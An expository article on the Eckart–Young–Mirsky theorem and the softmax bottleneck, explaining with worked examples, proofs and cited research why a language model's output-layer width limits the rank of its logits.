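# The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem and the rank limit on language models' output layers

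## How a language model turns a hidden state into next-token probabilities

The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem is a result in linear algebra about approximating a matrix, a rectangular table of numbers, with one of lower rank. A matrix's rank is, roughly, how many lists of numbers are needed to build all its rows. The theorem gives the smallest possible squared error for an approximation of a given rank.

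The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem is relevant to language models because of their last step, in which a model multiplies a list of a few thousand numbers by a fixed matrix to score every word or word-piece that might come next. The scores for all possible texts form a table of limited rank. If the probabilities behind real text form a table of much higher rank, every such model gets some of them wrong, and the theorem gives a lower bound on the error. Researchers disagree about whether this error matters.

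### From a context to a list of probabilities

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, such as words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Developers fix the model's vocabulary, the set of V different tokens it can predict, before training. The model assigns each of these V tokens a probability of coming next, given the preceding tokens, which are called the context.

Almost all of the network is used to turn the context into a hidden state h, a vector (an ordered list) of d numbers, where d is the hidden dimension. The last part is the output layer, or LM head. Its output matrix W has d columns and V rows, one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. To score a token, the layer multiplies the token's row by the hidden state, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get the token's logit.

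Logits can be any size and either sign, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function makes them so: it takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, the model's probability for it is

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_V)).

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels in the division, so only differences between logits matter. In *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) subtract one common vector from every row of W before compressing the matrix to four bits per weight. The subtraction leaves the uncompressed model's predictions unchanged, and on some models it makes the compressed version much closer to the original.

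Consider a toy model with d = 2 and V = 4. Suppose it produces the hidden state h = (1, 1) for the context "The cat slept on the". Suppose also that we know the true next-token probabilities, which are unknown for real text.

| Token | Vector in W | Logit | exp(logit) | Model's probability | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | (2, 1) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.644 | 0.5 |
| sofa | (1, 1) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.237 | 0.25 |
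| roof | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.087 | 0.125 |
| bed | (−1, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.032 | 0.125 |

### Scoring the prediction

The usual measure of error is cross-entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of the model's probability for each token, weighted by the true probabilities. In the toy case it is 1.315 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A perfect model would still score 1.213 nats, the entropy of the true distribution, because the next token is uncertain. The difference, 0.102 nats, is the KL divergence, the extra cross-entropy from predicting with the model's distribution instead of the true one. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

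Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy. The toy model's perplexity is 3.73, which corresponds to about the uncertainty of choosing among 3.73 equally likely tokens. A perfect model's perplexity would be 3.36.

Developers estimate cross-entropy from text by averaging the negative log-probability that the model gave to each token that came next. Training lowers this average. DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) compares the company's base models on internal documents, private code and academic material in bits per byte. This measure, which is related to perplexity, divides the total cross-entropy by the number of bytes in the text, so that models that split text into different tokens can be compared. DeepSeek tested mainly its own models because a perplexity test is impossible through a commercial model's API.

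### Why the scores have rank at most d

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of lists of numbers needed to build every row by scaling and adding them. A multiplication table of any size has rank 1 because each row is a multiple of the first. A table of random numbers usually has the highest rank possible for its shape.

The hidden states for N contexts form the rows of an N × d matrix H. The logit matrix HWᵀ, where Wᵀ is the transpose of W, contains the logits of all V tokens in all N contexts. In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) used this setup to ask whether any choice of H and W could reproduce the log-probability matrix A, the N × V table of logarithms of the true next-token probabilities.

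The limit on rank follows from writing out one row. For a context with hidden state h = (h₁, …, h_d), the row of logits is

h₁ × (first column of W) + h₂ × (second column of W) + … + h_d × (last column of W).

Each column of W is a list of V numbers. Every row of HWᵀ is a weighted sum of the same d columns, with only the weights h₁, …, h_d changing between contexts, so the rank of HWᵀ is at most d. This limit doesn't depend on N or on the number of parameters below the output layer. A deeper network can produce better weights, but it cannot add a column. Yang and colleagues show that even if the network can compute any function, no setting of its parameters reproduces the true distribution when d is too small for that distribution.

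In the toy model, give two further contexts the hidden states (1, −1) and (2, 0). The logit matrix is

| Hidden state | mat | sofa | roof | bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

The third row is the sum of the first two, because the third hidden state is the sum of the first two. There is also a pattern across the columns: in every row, twice the logit of "mat" plus the logit of "bed" equals three times the logit of "sofa". Softmax preserves it in the form

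q(mat)² × q(bed) = q(sofa)³,

and this holds for every hidden state that any network could send to this output matrix. The true probabilities break the rule, since 0.5² × 0.125 is about 0.031 and 0.25³ is about 0.016. The toy model can therefore never match them.

The hidden state (0.48, 0.85) gets much closer. It gives probabilities of about 0.472, 0.292, 0.125 and 0.111, and reduces the KL divergence from 0.102 nats to 0.005, the lowest this W allows. So most of the original error came from a poor hidden state, which more training might fix, and the small remainder came from the output layer.

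A different W would produce this distribution exactly. But the model uses the same W for every context, and a matrix that gives the right distribution for one context may make the right distribution for another impossible.

### How narrow current output layers are

In the models Yang and colleagues considered, the hidden state's dimension d was in the hundreds and the vocabulary size V could be on the order of 100,000. Using official configuration files, Kadav and colleagues list a vocabulary of 32,000 for Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and 202,048 for Llama 4 (2025). Hidden states have also grown wider, but d is still far smaller than V.

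| Model | Vocabulary size V | Hidden dimension d | V/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B (2026) | 248,320 | 2,560 | 97 |
| gpt-oss-20b (2025) | 201,088 | 2,880 | 70 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 163,840 | 7,168 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 129,280 | 7,168 | 18 |

The figures for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b are from Kadav and colleagues, who count every row of the output matrix, including spare rows that stand for no token. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the width and rounds the vocabulary to 160K; the exact size is in the configuration file that Moonshot AI published with the weights. The report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the width of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and rounds the vocabulary to 128K; the exact size is in NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.deepseek_v4.config*, a documentation page for software that runs the model.

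Kimi K3 has 93 layers and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61, but both have a hidden dimension of 7,168, so the rank of their logits can be at most 7,168. A linear output layer with vocabulary size V and hidden dimension d obeys at least V − d − 1 independent rules of the kind that constrain the toy model. This minimum is 1 for the toy model and 156,671 for a layer of Kimi K3's size.

The ratio of vocabulary size to hidden dimension, V/d, is generally highest in small models, because developers tend to keep one vocabulary for a whole family of models and the larger members are generally wider. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, lists a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens for all nine of Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Google's *Introducing Gemma 3 270M* describes a model with 270 million parameters, of which 170 million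 are in token vectors. Its hidden dimension is only 640, according to a user's question on the model's Hugging Face page, *head_dim in config*, so with Gemma's usual vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, V/d is about 410.

The obvious reason not to set d equal to V is the memory and computation it would require. The output layer has V × d weights, and the model uses all of them for every token it generates. In Qwen3.5-4B, that is already 636 million weights, about 16% of the model's nominal four billion parameters. With d equal to V, the output layer alone would have about 62 billion.

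A large V/d allows for a mismatch between what the layer can express and what language requires, but it doesn't show that one exists. A table with 200,000 columns can still have rank 5.

### The argument in four premises

The case that narrow output layers harm language models comes down to four claims.

1. The logit matrix HWᵀ has rank at most d.
2. A theorem fixes the least error that any matrix of rank d must make in approximating a given target.
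3. The true log-probability matrix A has much of its weight beyond d dimensions.
4. The resulting error costs the model something that matters.

Premises 1 and 2 are mathematical results. The short calculation above proves the first for any output layer that is linear up to the softmax. Google's Gemma 4 is one exception. As Kadav and colleagues note, it passes its logits through a tanh function, which caps large values, and applying a nonlinear function to each entry of a matrix can raise its rank. The second premise is the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, which gives the smallest squared error possible at a given rank in terms of the target's singular values, numbers that measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its principal directions. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so applying the theorem to a language model requires a small correction,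 but this does not make up for a layer that is thousands of dimensions too narrow.

Premise 3 is an empirical claim about language, which Yang and colleagues propose as a hypothesis. They concede that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to prove rigorously, since nobody has access to the true distribution. They argue that next-word probabilities depend on subtle differences in context. For example, "korea" is likely to follow "north" in an article on international politics but unlikely to in a textbook on US domestic history. They also argue that if A had low rank, a few hundred basic meanings, added and subtracted in various proportions, would generate all the others, and they know of no such set of meanings in linguistics or cognitive science. Finally, their own higher-rank model beat conventional ones on several benchmarks.

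The argument from basic meanings is somewhat weaker than it once was, because it is much harder to be confident that 7,168 basic meanings would be too few. High rank alone would also not establish the premise, which is about how the weight is distributed across dimensions. A matrix can have the highest possible rank while a few dozen dimensions account for nearly everything in it.

People who agree on all the mathematics disagree about premise 4. The theorem weights squared errors in log-probability equally, whether the token is likely or has one chance in a billion, but cross-entropy does not. Godey and Artzi (2026) write in *Lost in Backpropagation* that the constraint on rank "is weaker than it might appear". They prove that even with d = 2, an output layer can bring the most likely token's probability arbitrarily close to its correct value, however large the vocabulary. They still think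 that narrow output layers do serious harm during training, when the error signal has to pass back through the same narrow layer, and that a bound on what the finished model can express would not capture this harm.

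## The best approximation of a matrix by one of lower rank

The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem gives how close a matrix B of rank at most r can come to any given matrix A. The distance between them is usually measured by the Frobenius norm ‖A − B‖_F, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A − B.

The textbook chapter *The Singular Value Decomposition (SVD)* uses the example of a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). Its rank is 2, because neither row is a multiple of the other, and its squared Frobenius norm is 9 + 0 + 16 + 25 = 50. Replacing the top row with zeros reduces the rank to 1, with a squared error of 9. Replacing it instead with the closest multiple of the bottom row, about (1.17, 1.46), lowers the squared error to 5.49. The lowest possible squared error for a rank-1 matrix is 5, and reaching it requires changing all four entries.

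### The singular value decomposition

The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into rank-1 pieces, in order of size. For a matrix A of rank R it is

A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ_R u_R v_Rᵀ.

Each u is a column of numbers and each vᵀ is a row. Their product uvᵀ is a multiplication table, with the numbers in u down the side and those in v along the top. All the vectors have length 1, the u's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the v's. The multipliers σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the singular values, which are zero after the R-th.

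The singular values measure how much A stretches certain vectors. Multiplying v₁ by A gives σ₁u₁, a vector σ₁ times as long, and A stretches no other unit vector by more than that. Among the vectors perpendicular to v₁, A stretches v₂ the most, by a factor of σ₂, and so on.

Every matrix has such a decomposition. The matrix AᵀA is symmetric, and a symmetric matrix always has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, vectors that it rescales without turning. Let the v's be these eigenvectors, at length 1. The factor by which AᵀA rescales vᵢ is the squared length of Avᵢ, so it cannot be negative, and σᵢ is its square root. Finally, let uᵢ = Avᵢ/σᵢ wherever σᵢ is not zero. The u's are then automatically perpendicular, since for i ≠ j

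uᵢᵀuⱼ = vᵢᵀ(AᵀAvⱼ)/(σᵢσⱼ) = σⱼ² vᵢᵀvⱼ/(σᵢσⱼ) = 0.

In the example, AᵀA has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). It multiplies the vector (1, 1) by 45 and the vector (−1, 1) by 5, so the singular values are √45 ≈ 6.71 and √5 ≈ 2.24. The two pieces are

| | A | First piece, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ | Second piece, σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | (3, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, −1.5) |
| Row 2 | (4, 5) | (4.5, 4.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |

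The squared singular values add up to 45 + 5 = 50, the squared Frobenius norm. The two are equal for every matrix because the diagonal entries of AᵀA add up to the sum of all squared entries of A, and the diagonal entries of a symmetric matrix have the same sum as its eigenvalues, which for AᵀA are the σᵢ².

### The theorem

Let A_r be the truncated decomposition, the sum of the first r pieces. The theorem is that for every matrix B of rank at most r,

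‖A − B‖_F ≥ ‖A − A_r‖_F = √(σ_{r+1}² + σ_{r+2}² + …).

The right-hand side is the spectral tail beyond r. In the example, the best rank-1 matrix is the first piece, with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5), and its error is √5.

The size of the tail depends on how quickly the singular values fall, and the rank of A gives little information about that. Eckart and Young (1936), in *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank*, show that the error is at most ‖A‖_F × √(1 − r/R), where R is the rank of A. The error equals this bound when all the non-zero singular values of A are equal. Reducing such a matrix from rank 1,000 to rank 100 leaves an error of about 95% of its norm.

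At the other extreme, the textbook chapter gives a 4 × 4 matrix with 1, 2 and 3 just above the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its nonzero singular values are 3, 2 and 1. Putting 1/60,000 in the bottom left corner raises the rank from 3 to 4, the highest possible. But the new singular value is only 1/60,000, so a rank-3 matrix still approximates the whole matrix to within that amount.

### The proof

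The proof depends on an inequality that Hermann Weyl published in 1912. The argument below for this inequality comes from *On the Early History of the Singular Value Decomposition* (Stewart, 1993), which reconstructs it from Weyl's paper. Here σᵢ(M) denotes the i-th singular value of a matrix M.

**Step 1.** If B has rank at most r, then σ₁(A − B) ≥ σ_{r+1}(A).

Consider the vectors z = a₁v₁ + … + a_{r+1}v_{r+1}, where the v's come from the decomposition of A. The requirement Bz = 0 amounts to at most r independent equations in the r + 1 unknowns a₁, …, a_{r+1}. It therefore has a solution other than zero, which we can scale so that z has length 1. For this z,

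(A − B)z = Az = a₁σ₁u₁ + … + a_{r+1}σ_{r+1}u_{r+1}.

Because the u's are perpendicular, the squared length of this vector is a₁²σ₁² + … + a_{r+1}²σ_{r+1}². The squares of the a's add up to 1 and no σ in the sum is smaller than σ_{r+1}, so the squared length is at least σ_{r+1}². A − B therefore stretches some unit vector by a factor of at least σ_{r+1}(A), so its largest singular value is at least σ_{r+1}(A).

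**Step 2 (Weyl's inequality).** For any two matrices X and Y of the same shape,

σ_{i+j−1}(X + Y) ≤ σᵢ(X) + σⱼ(Y).

Let X′ be the first i − 1 pieces of X, and Y′ the first j − 1 pieces of Y. What remains of X has largest singular value σᵢ(X), and what remains of Y has largest singular value σⱼ(Y). A sum of two matrices cannot stretch a vector by more than the two stretches added together, so

σ₁(X + Y − X′ − Y′) ≤ σᵢ(X) + σⱼ(Y).

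X′ + Y′ has rank at most i + j − 2, so by step 1 the left-hand side is at least σ_{i+j−1}(X + Y). This proves the inequality.

**Step 3.** The rest takes only a few lines, as in Shiozaki (2026), in *The Eckart–Young–Mirsky Theorem*. Set X = A − B, Y = B and j = r + 1. Since B has rank at most r, σ_{r+1}(B) = 0, and Weyl's inequality becomes

σ_{i+r}(A) ≤ σᵢ(A − B) for every i.

Square both sides and add them up over i. The squares of the singular values of A − B add up to its squared Frobenius norm, so

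‖A − B‖_F² ≥ σ_{r+1}(A)² + σ_{r+2}(A)² + …

The matrix A_r attains this bound, because A − A_r consists of exactly the pieces after the r-th. That completes the proof.

Weyl's inequality also shows that singular values are stable. Setting j = 1 shows that adding a matrix E to A cannot raise any singular value by more than σ₁(E), and applying the inequality to A + E and −E shows that none can fall by more than that. Rank is not stable in this way, as the example with the entry of 1/60,000 showed.

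### When several matrices are equally good

If A has rank r or less, its best approximation is A itself. If its rank is higher, A_r is the only best approximation in the Frobenius norm exactly when σ_r > σ_{r+1}. Golub, Hoffman and Stewart (1987) state this condition in *A Generalization of the Eckart-Young-Mirsky Matrix Approximation Theorem*. When σ_r = σ_{r+1}, the choice of which piece to keep is arbitrary.

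The simplest example of a tie is the 2×2 identity matrix, whose singular values are both 1. Several rank-1 matrices are at the least possible distance from it, which is 1. They include the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), and the matrix with all four entries equal to ½. Since tied approximations all have the same error, a tie doesn't affect an argument that uses the theorem only as a lower bound on the error.

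### Who proved what

Eugenio Beltrami and Camille Jordan discovered the singular value decomposition independently and published it in 1873 and 1874. Erhard Schmidt proved the approximation theorem in 1907 for integral operators, where a function of two continuous variables replaces the matrix. Stewart calls Schmidt's proof "certainly not pretty" and prefers Weyl's. Weyl wrote out only the symmetric case and noted in a footnote that the argument also covers the general one.

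Eckart and Young came to the problem from psychology. Factor theory assumes that a matrix of low rank closely approximates a table of people's scores on different tests, because a few underlying abilities account for most of the differences. Eckart and Young asked which matrix of a given rank is closest in the least-squares sense, and found that it is the truncated singular value decomposition. They took the existence of the decomposition as known, but warned that the arithmetic might be prohibitive in practice. In 1965, Golub and William Kahan proposed an algorithm for computing the decomposition.

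Stewart calls the 1936 result a rediscovery of Schmidt's theorem and says the name "Eckart-Young theorem" is incorrect. His objection has had little effect on usage, and he co-authored the 1987 paper with the name in its title.

In 1960, Leon Mirsky showed that A_r is also a best approximation in every unitarily invariant norm. These norms do not change when the matrix is rotated or reflected from either side, so they depend only on its singular values. In *An elementary proof of Mirsky's low rank approximation theorem*, Li and Strang start from the inequality in step 3: each singular value of A − B is at least as large as the corresponding one of A − A_r. They then only need to show that raising a singular value never lowers the norm.

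Suppose a diagonal matrix has an entry tξ, with t between 0 and 1. The matrix is a weighted average of two matrices that differ from it only in that entry, where one has ξ and the other has −ξ. These two have the same singular values and therefore the same norm. The norm of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the norms, so replacing tξ with ξ cannot lower the norm. Repeating this for each entry in turn gives Mirsky's theorem.

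One such norm is the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value. The least error in this norm is σ_{r+1}, and there can be many best approximations even without a tie. In the running example, multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (3, 3) by any number from 1 to 2 gives an approximation with a spectral error of √5, but only the factor 1.5 gives the smallest Frobenius error.

### What the proof takes for granted

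The last step of the proof replaces a sum over entries with a sum over singular values. This step requires every entry to be known, all entries to count equally, and the errors to be squared.

If we add up absolute errors instead of squared ones, the truncated decomposition may not be the best approximation. In the example, its absolute errors add up to 1.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4, while replacing the original matrix's top row with zeros gives a total of 3.

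The theorem also requires that B be free to differ from A in any entry. Golub and colleagues solve the problem in which some columns of A must stay fixed. Their method projects the other columns onto the span of the fixed columns, then truncates the remainder. If the first column of the example must stay at (3, 4), the second becomes (2.4, 3.2) and the squared error rises from 5 to 9. If the fixed column is all ones, the method subtracts the mean from each of the other columns before truncating. The small correction that softmax requires is similar but applies to rows instead of columns.

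When entries are missing, there may be no best approximation, as Gillis and Glineur (2010) show in *Low-Rank Matrix Approximation with Weights or Missing Data is NP-hard*. Suppose the 4 in the example is unknown, so only the errors on 3, 0 and 5 count. The matrix with rows (3, ε) and (15/ε, 5) has rank 1 for any nonzero ε, and its only error on the known entries is ε. The error can therefore be as small as one likes, but it can't be zero, because no number in place of the 4 makes one row a multiple of the other.

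### Unequal weights

Suppose that squared errors in the top row of the example count double. The truncated decomposition then has a weighted squared error of 2 × (2.25 + 2.25) + 0.25 + 0.25 = 9.5. The rank-one matrix with rows of about (1.83, 1.46) and (4.88, 3.90) has a lower error of 9.

We can still solve this weighted problem easily by multiplying the top row by √2, truncating the decomposition of the new matrix, and dividing the top row by √2 again. The same method works whenever each entry's weight is a number for its row times a number for its column, that is, when the table of weights has rank 1. It therefore works when a language model's contexts are weighted by how often they occur, but generally not when each token is weighted by its probability in each context, which is roughly what cross-entropy does.

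Srebro and Jaakkola (2003) explain in *Weighted Low-Rank Approximations* why the method fails for other weights. Without weights, the same set of perpendicular vectors works for every row of the matrix, but with general weights, which vectors count as perpendicular depends on the row, so no single set works for all of them. There is then no closed-form solution in general, and one cannot always get the best matrix of rank r + 1 by adding a rank-one matrix to the best one of rank r.

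Weights also make it riskier to search for the answer by gradual improvement. Without weights, any low-rank matrix that no small change can improve is a best approximation. Srebro and Jaakkola show that this can fail with weights, using the matrix with rows (1, 1.1) and (1, −1) and extra weight on the diagonal. When the diagonal entries have weight 2 and the others weight 1, the lowest weighted squared error at rank 1 is about 2.27, near the matrix with rows (0.68, 1.41) and (−0.33, −0.68). But a search that starts in the wrong place can stop at another local minimum, where the error is about 2.61, near the matrix with rows (0.65, −0.32) and (1.34, −0.65).

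Ignoring the weights can greatly increase the error. Srebro and Jaakkola generated 1,000 × 30 matrices of rank 3, added noise whose variance differed between entries by a factor of up to 100, and tried to recover the originals. When they weighted each entry by the inverse of its noise variance, the recovery error was generally more than twenty times smaller than with ordinary truncation. When the variances differed by at most a factor of two, the improvement was about 10%.

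Gillis and Glineur prove that the general weighted problem is NP-hard, even at rank 1 and even if an answer within some small tolerance is enough. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and finding one would prove P = NP.

Their proof starts from the problem of finding the largest block of 1s in a table of 0s and 1s, where a block is the set of entries at which some chosen rows cross some chosen columns. It gives each 1 a weight of 1 and each 0 a very large weight. A good rank-1 approximation must then be almost exactly 0 wherever the table is 0, which forces it to be close to 0 outside a single block of 1s. Each 1 outside that block adds about 1 to the error, so the least error is close to the number of 1s outside the largest block. Finding that number is already known to be NP-hard. In their 3 × 3 illustration, with weights of 100 on the 0s, the table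 has four blocks of 1s that cannot be enlarged, and the error has four local minima, one near each block.

Weighted low-rank approximation is hard in the worst case, but Srebro and Jaakkola found that gradient methods usually avoided false minima. *Reweighted Solutions for Weighted Low Rank Approximation* (2024) notes that researchers have used weighted approximation to improve the compression of large language models, with weights that reflect each parameter's importance.

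The unweighted theorem still bounds the weighted error. If every weight lies between a and b, the smallest possible weighted squared error is between a times and b times the squared spectral tail. In the example with the doubled top row, the bounds are 5 and 10, and the true value is 9. But if the smallest weight is a billionth of the largest, the upper bound is a billion times the lower.

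## What rank a softmax layer needs, and its least error when it falls short

Adding a constant to all the logits of a context doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so many logit matrices give the true probabilities, and their ranks are not all the same. Before applying the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, we need to know the lowest of these ranks.

### The softmax bottleneck theorem

Let 1ᵀ be a row of V ones, and let c be a column of N numbers, one for each context. The matrix A + c1ᵀ is A with each entry of c added to every entry in the corresponding row. Yang and colleagues prove two facts about matrices of this form.

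The first is that they are exactly the logit matrices that give the true probabilities. They all give these probabilities because the constant added to each row cancels in the softmax. Conversely, if two rows of logits give the same probabilities, then the difference between any two tokens' logits is the same in both rows, because it is the log of the ratio of their probabilities, and so the rows differ only by a constant.

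The second fact is that the ranks of any two of these matrices differ by at most 1. Every row of one matrix is a linear combination of 1ᵀ and the rows of the other, so its rank is higher by at most 1. The same argument works with the two matrices swapped.

The logit matrix HWᵀ has rank at most d. If d < rank(A) − 1, then d is lower than the rank of every matrix A + c1ᵀ, so the model's probabilities must be wrong in at least one context. This is the softmax bottleneck theorem. It also holds for a language with infinitely many contexts, since the matrix for a finite subset of them can already have too high a rank.

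Yang and colleagues also prove a converse. If d is at least the lowest rank among the matrices A + c1ᵀ, and the network can compute any function of the context, then some setting of the parameters gives every probability exactly.

### The exact condition

The lowest rank is either rank(A) or rank(A) − 1, and the theorem doesn't settle which. Row-centring does. Let C be the V × V matrix with 1 − 1/V on the diagonal and −1/V everywhere else. Multiplying A by C subtracts from each row its own mean, so AC is the row-centred A. The lowest rank among the matrices A + c1ᵀ is the rank of AC:

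1. AC is itself one of these matrices, with c equal to minus the row means.
2. Since 1ᵀC = 0, (A + c1ᵀ)C = AC for every c.
3. Multiplying by C cannot raise a rank, so rank(AC) ≤ rank(A + c1ᵀ) for every c.

A softmax layer can therefore exactly reproduce the true distributions if and only if d ≥ rank(AC), assuming the network can produce any hidden states.

Row-centring is also useful for studying a model through its API. Commercial APIs usually return log-probabilities instead of logits, and the two differ by a constant in each context. Row-centring removes the constant, so row-centred log-probabilities equal row-centred logits. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) use it this way in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, where they call it by its statistical name, the centred log-ratio transform.

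Each row of AC sums to zero, so its rank is at most V − 1, and a layer of that width can represent any table of positive probabilities. Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini (2025) point out in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* that a smaller width cannot represent every possible distribution over V outcomes. They study models that fill in missing facts in a database, such as which drugs treat which diseases. These models have the same kind of output layer, but often choose among 100,000 to a billion entities with a width of only 100 to 10,000.

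### Why rank(A) ≤ d + 1 is not enough

C sends only multiples of the all-ones vector to zero, so the rank of AC is rank(A) − 1 if some weighted sum of A's rows equals 1ᵀ, and rank(A) otherwise. Therefore, rank(A) ≤ d + 1 is necessary but not sufficient for an exact match.

Godey and Artzi state it as both. Their Corollary A.3 is that a model can reach the lowest possible cross-entropy on its training data "if and only if" the log-probability matrix has rank at most d + 1. The "only if" half is correct. Two contexts and three tokens are enough to refute the "if" half:

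| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Context 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The layer needs d = 2, the rank of the row-centred matrix. The corollary implies that d = 1 is enough, because A has only two rows and so has rank at most 2. With d = 1, each token has a single weight w and each context a single number h. In context 1, tokens 2 and 3 are equally likely and h is not zero, so their weights must be equal. They would then have the same probability in every context, but their probabilities differ in context 2.

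If the second context instead gave each token a probability of 1/3, A would still have rank 2, but d = 1 would be enough. Its row of logarithms would be a multiple of 1ᵀ, so row-centring would turn it into zeros, which a hidden state of 0 reproduces.

*Sigsoftmax* (Kanai, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2018) helps explain the mistake by showing that the log-probabilities from a softmax layer always lie in the space spanned by the d columns of W and the all-ones vector. This space can have d + 1 dimensions, but one of them is always the all-ones direction, which helps only if A's rows can also produce it. With d in the thousands, the error in the corollary makes no practical difference.

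### Biases, normalisation and zeros

A softmax layer can match any d contexts exactly if their probabilities are all positive. It does so when the i-th column of W holds the log-probabilities of the i-th context, and that context's hidden state has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The bottleneck can therefore appear only when more than d contexts share the same W.

Some output layers also have a bias, a fixed number for each token that the layer adds to that token's logit in every context. Kanai and colleagues note that this can give the logits one more dimension. The exact condition is that d must be at least the rank of AC after we also subtract the mean of each column, which follows from applying the three-line proof above to columns instead of rows. With a bias, a layer can match any d + 1 contexts. For example, it can match the two contexts in the table with d = 1 by using the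 log-probabilities of context 1 as the bias and the difference between the two contexts as the only column of W.

Virtually all current language models normalise the hidden state just before the output layer, usually by rescaling it to a fixed length, which limits the hidden states the network can produce. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) show in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that a model's row-centred outputs therefore all lie on the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse. They took outputs from four open models, including Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss, and found that each output was several orders of magnitude closer to its own model's ellipse than to any other model's.

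With normalisation, d ≥ rank(AC) is still necessary but no longer sufficient. For example, a layer with d = 1 has only two possible hidden states, so it can produce only two distributions. For a finite number of contexts, one extra dimension is always enough. If the extra column of W is all zeros, the hidden state's extra coordinate doesn't affect the logits, so the network can use it to bring the hidden state to the required length.

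Zero probabilities are a more serious complication. The logarithm of zero is not finite, so Yang and colleagues assume that every true probability is positive, as do Godey and Artzi in their corollary. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so no layer, however wide, can match a distribution that contains one. But a layer can come as close as we like, sometimes with very few dimensions. Suppose each context has only one possible next token. By Godey and Artzi's result on the most likely token, a layer with d = 2 can then bring the cross-entropy as close to zero as we like. Yet if every token is the only possible one in some context, and we replace the zeros with any small positive number, the rank of AC is V − 1.

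This matters when researchers estimate A from text. Most long contexts occur only once, so the observed distribution for each has a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. Any finite log-probabilities for the other tokens must then come from smoothing or a model, and much of the estimated matrix's rank comes from these values.

### The ranks of W, A and the probability matrix

The theorem is about the rank of the log-probability matrix. The matrix of the probabilities themselves, P, can have a very different rank. Consider a layer with d = 1 whose three tokens have weights 0, 1 and 2:

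| Hidden state | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| ln 2 | 0, ln 2, ln 4 | 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 |
| ln 3 | 0, ln 3, ln 9 | 1/13, 3/13, 9/13 |

Here W has rank 1, A has rank 2 and P has rank 3. The same construction works for a vocabulary of any size V. If the weights are 0, 1, 2, …, V − 1, then V different hidden states give a P of rank V, although the layer has only one dimension. So a high-rank probability matrix is not evidence that a softmax layer is too narrow.

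P can also have a lower rank than A. Suppose four tokens have probabilities (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8) in texts on one topic and (1/8, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2) in texts on another. In a third context the topic is uncertain, with a 3/4 chance of being the first. Its probabilities are a weighted average of the other two rows, (13/32, 7/32, 5/32, 7/32), so P has rank 2. But taking logarithms does not preserve averages, and the row-centred A has rank 3, the highest possible with four tokens. A softmax layer therefore needs d = 3 to represent uncertainty between only two topics. Mixtures of softmaxes, which average several distributions, can reach higher rank for the same reason.

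A theorem called "Low-rank probabilities" in the 2024 paper by Finlayson and colleagues states that a model's output distributions lie in a d-dimensional subspace of the set of all distributions. The theorem is correct, but it may seem to contradict the first example because it uses an unusual kind of addition. To add two distributions, we multiply their probabilities token by token and rescale the result to sum to 1. Under ordinary addition, the outputs form a curved surface with d dimensions, as Badreddine and colleagues describe, and points on a curved surface can span a space of much higher dimension.

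If W has rank lower than d, that rank replaces d in every condition above. Even if W has rank d, the logits can have lower rank if the hidden states don't span all d dimensions. In Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, the hidden states of OpenAI's GPT-2 Small have 768 entries but appear to vary in only 757 directions. At higher numerical precision, they vary in all 768, though only very weakly in about a dozen.

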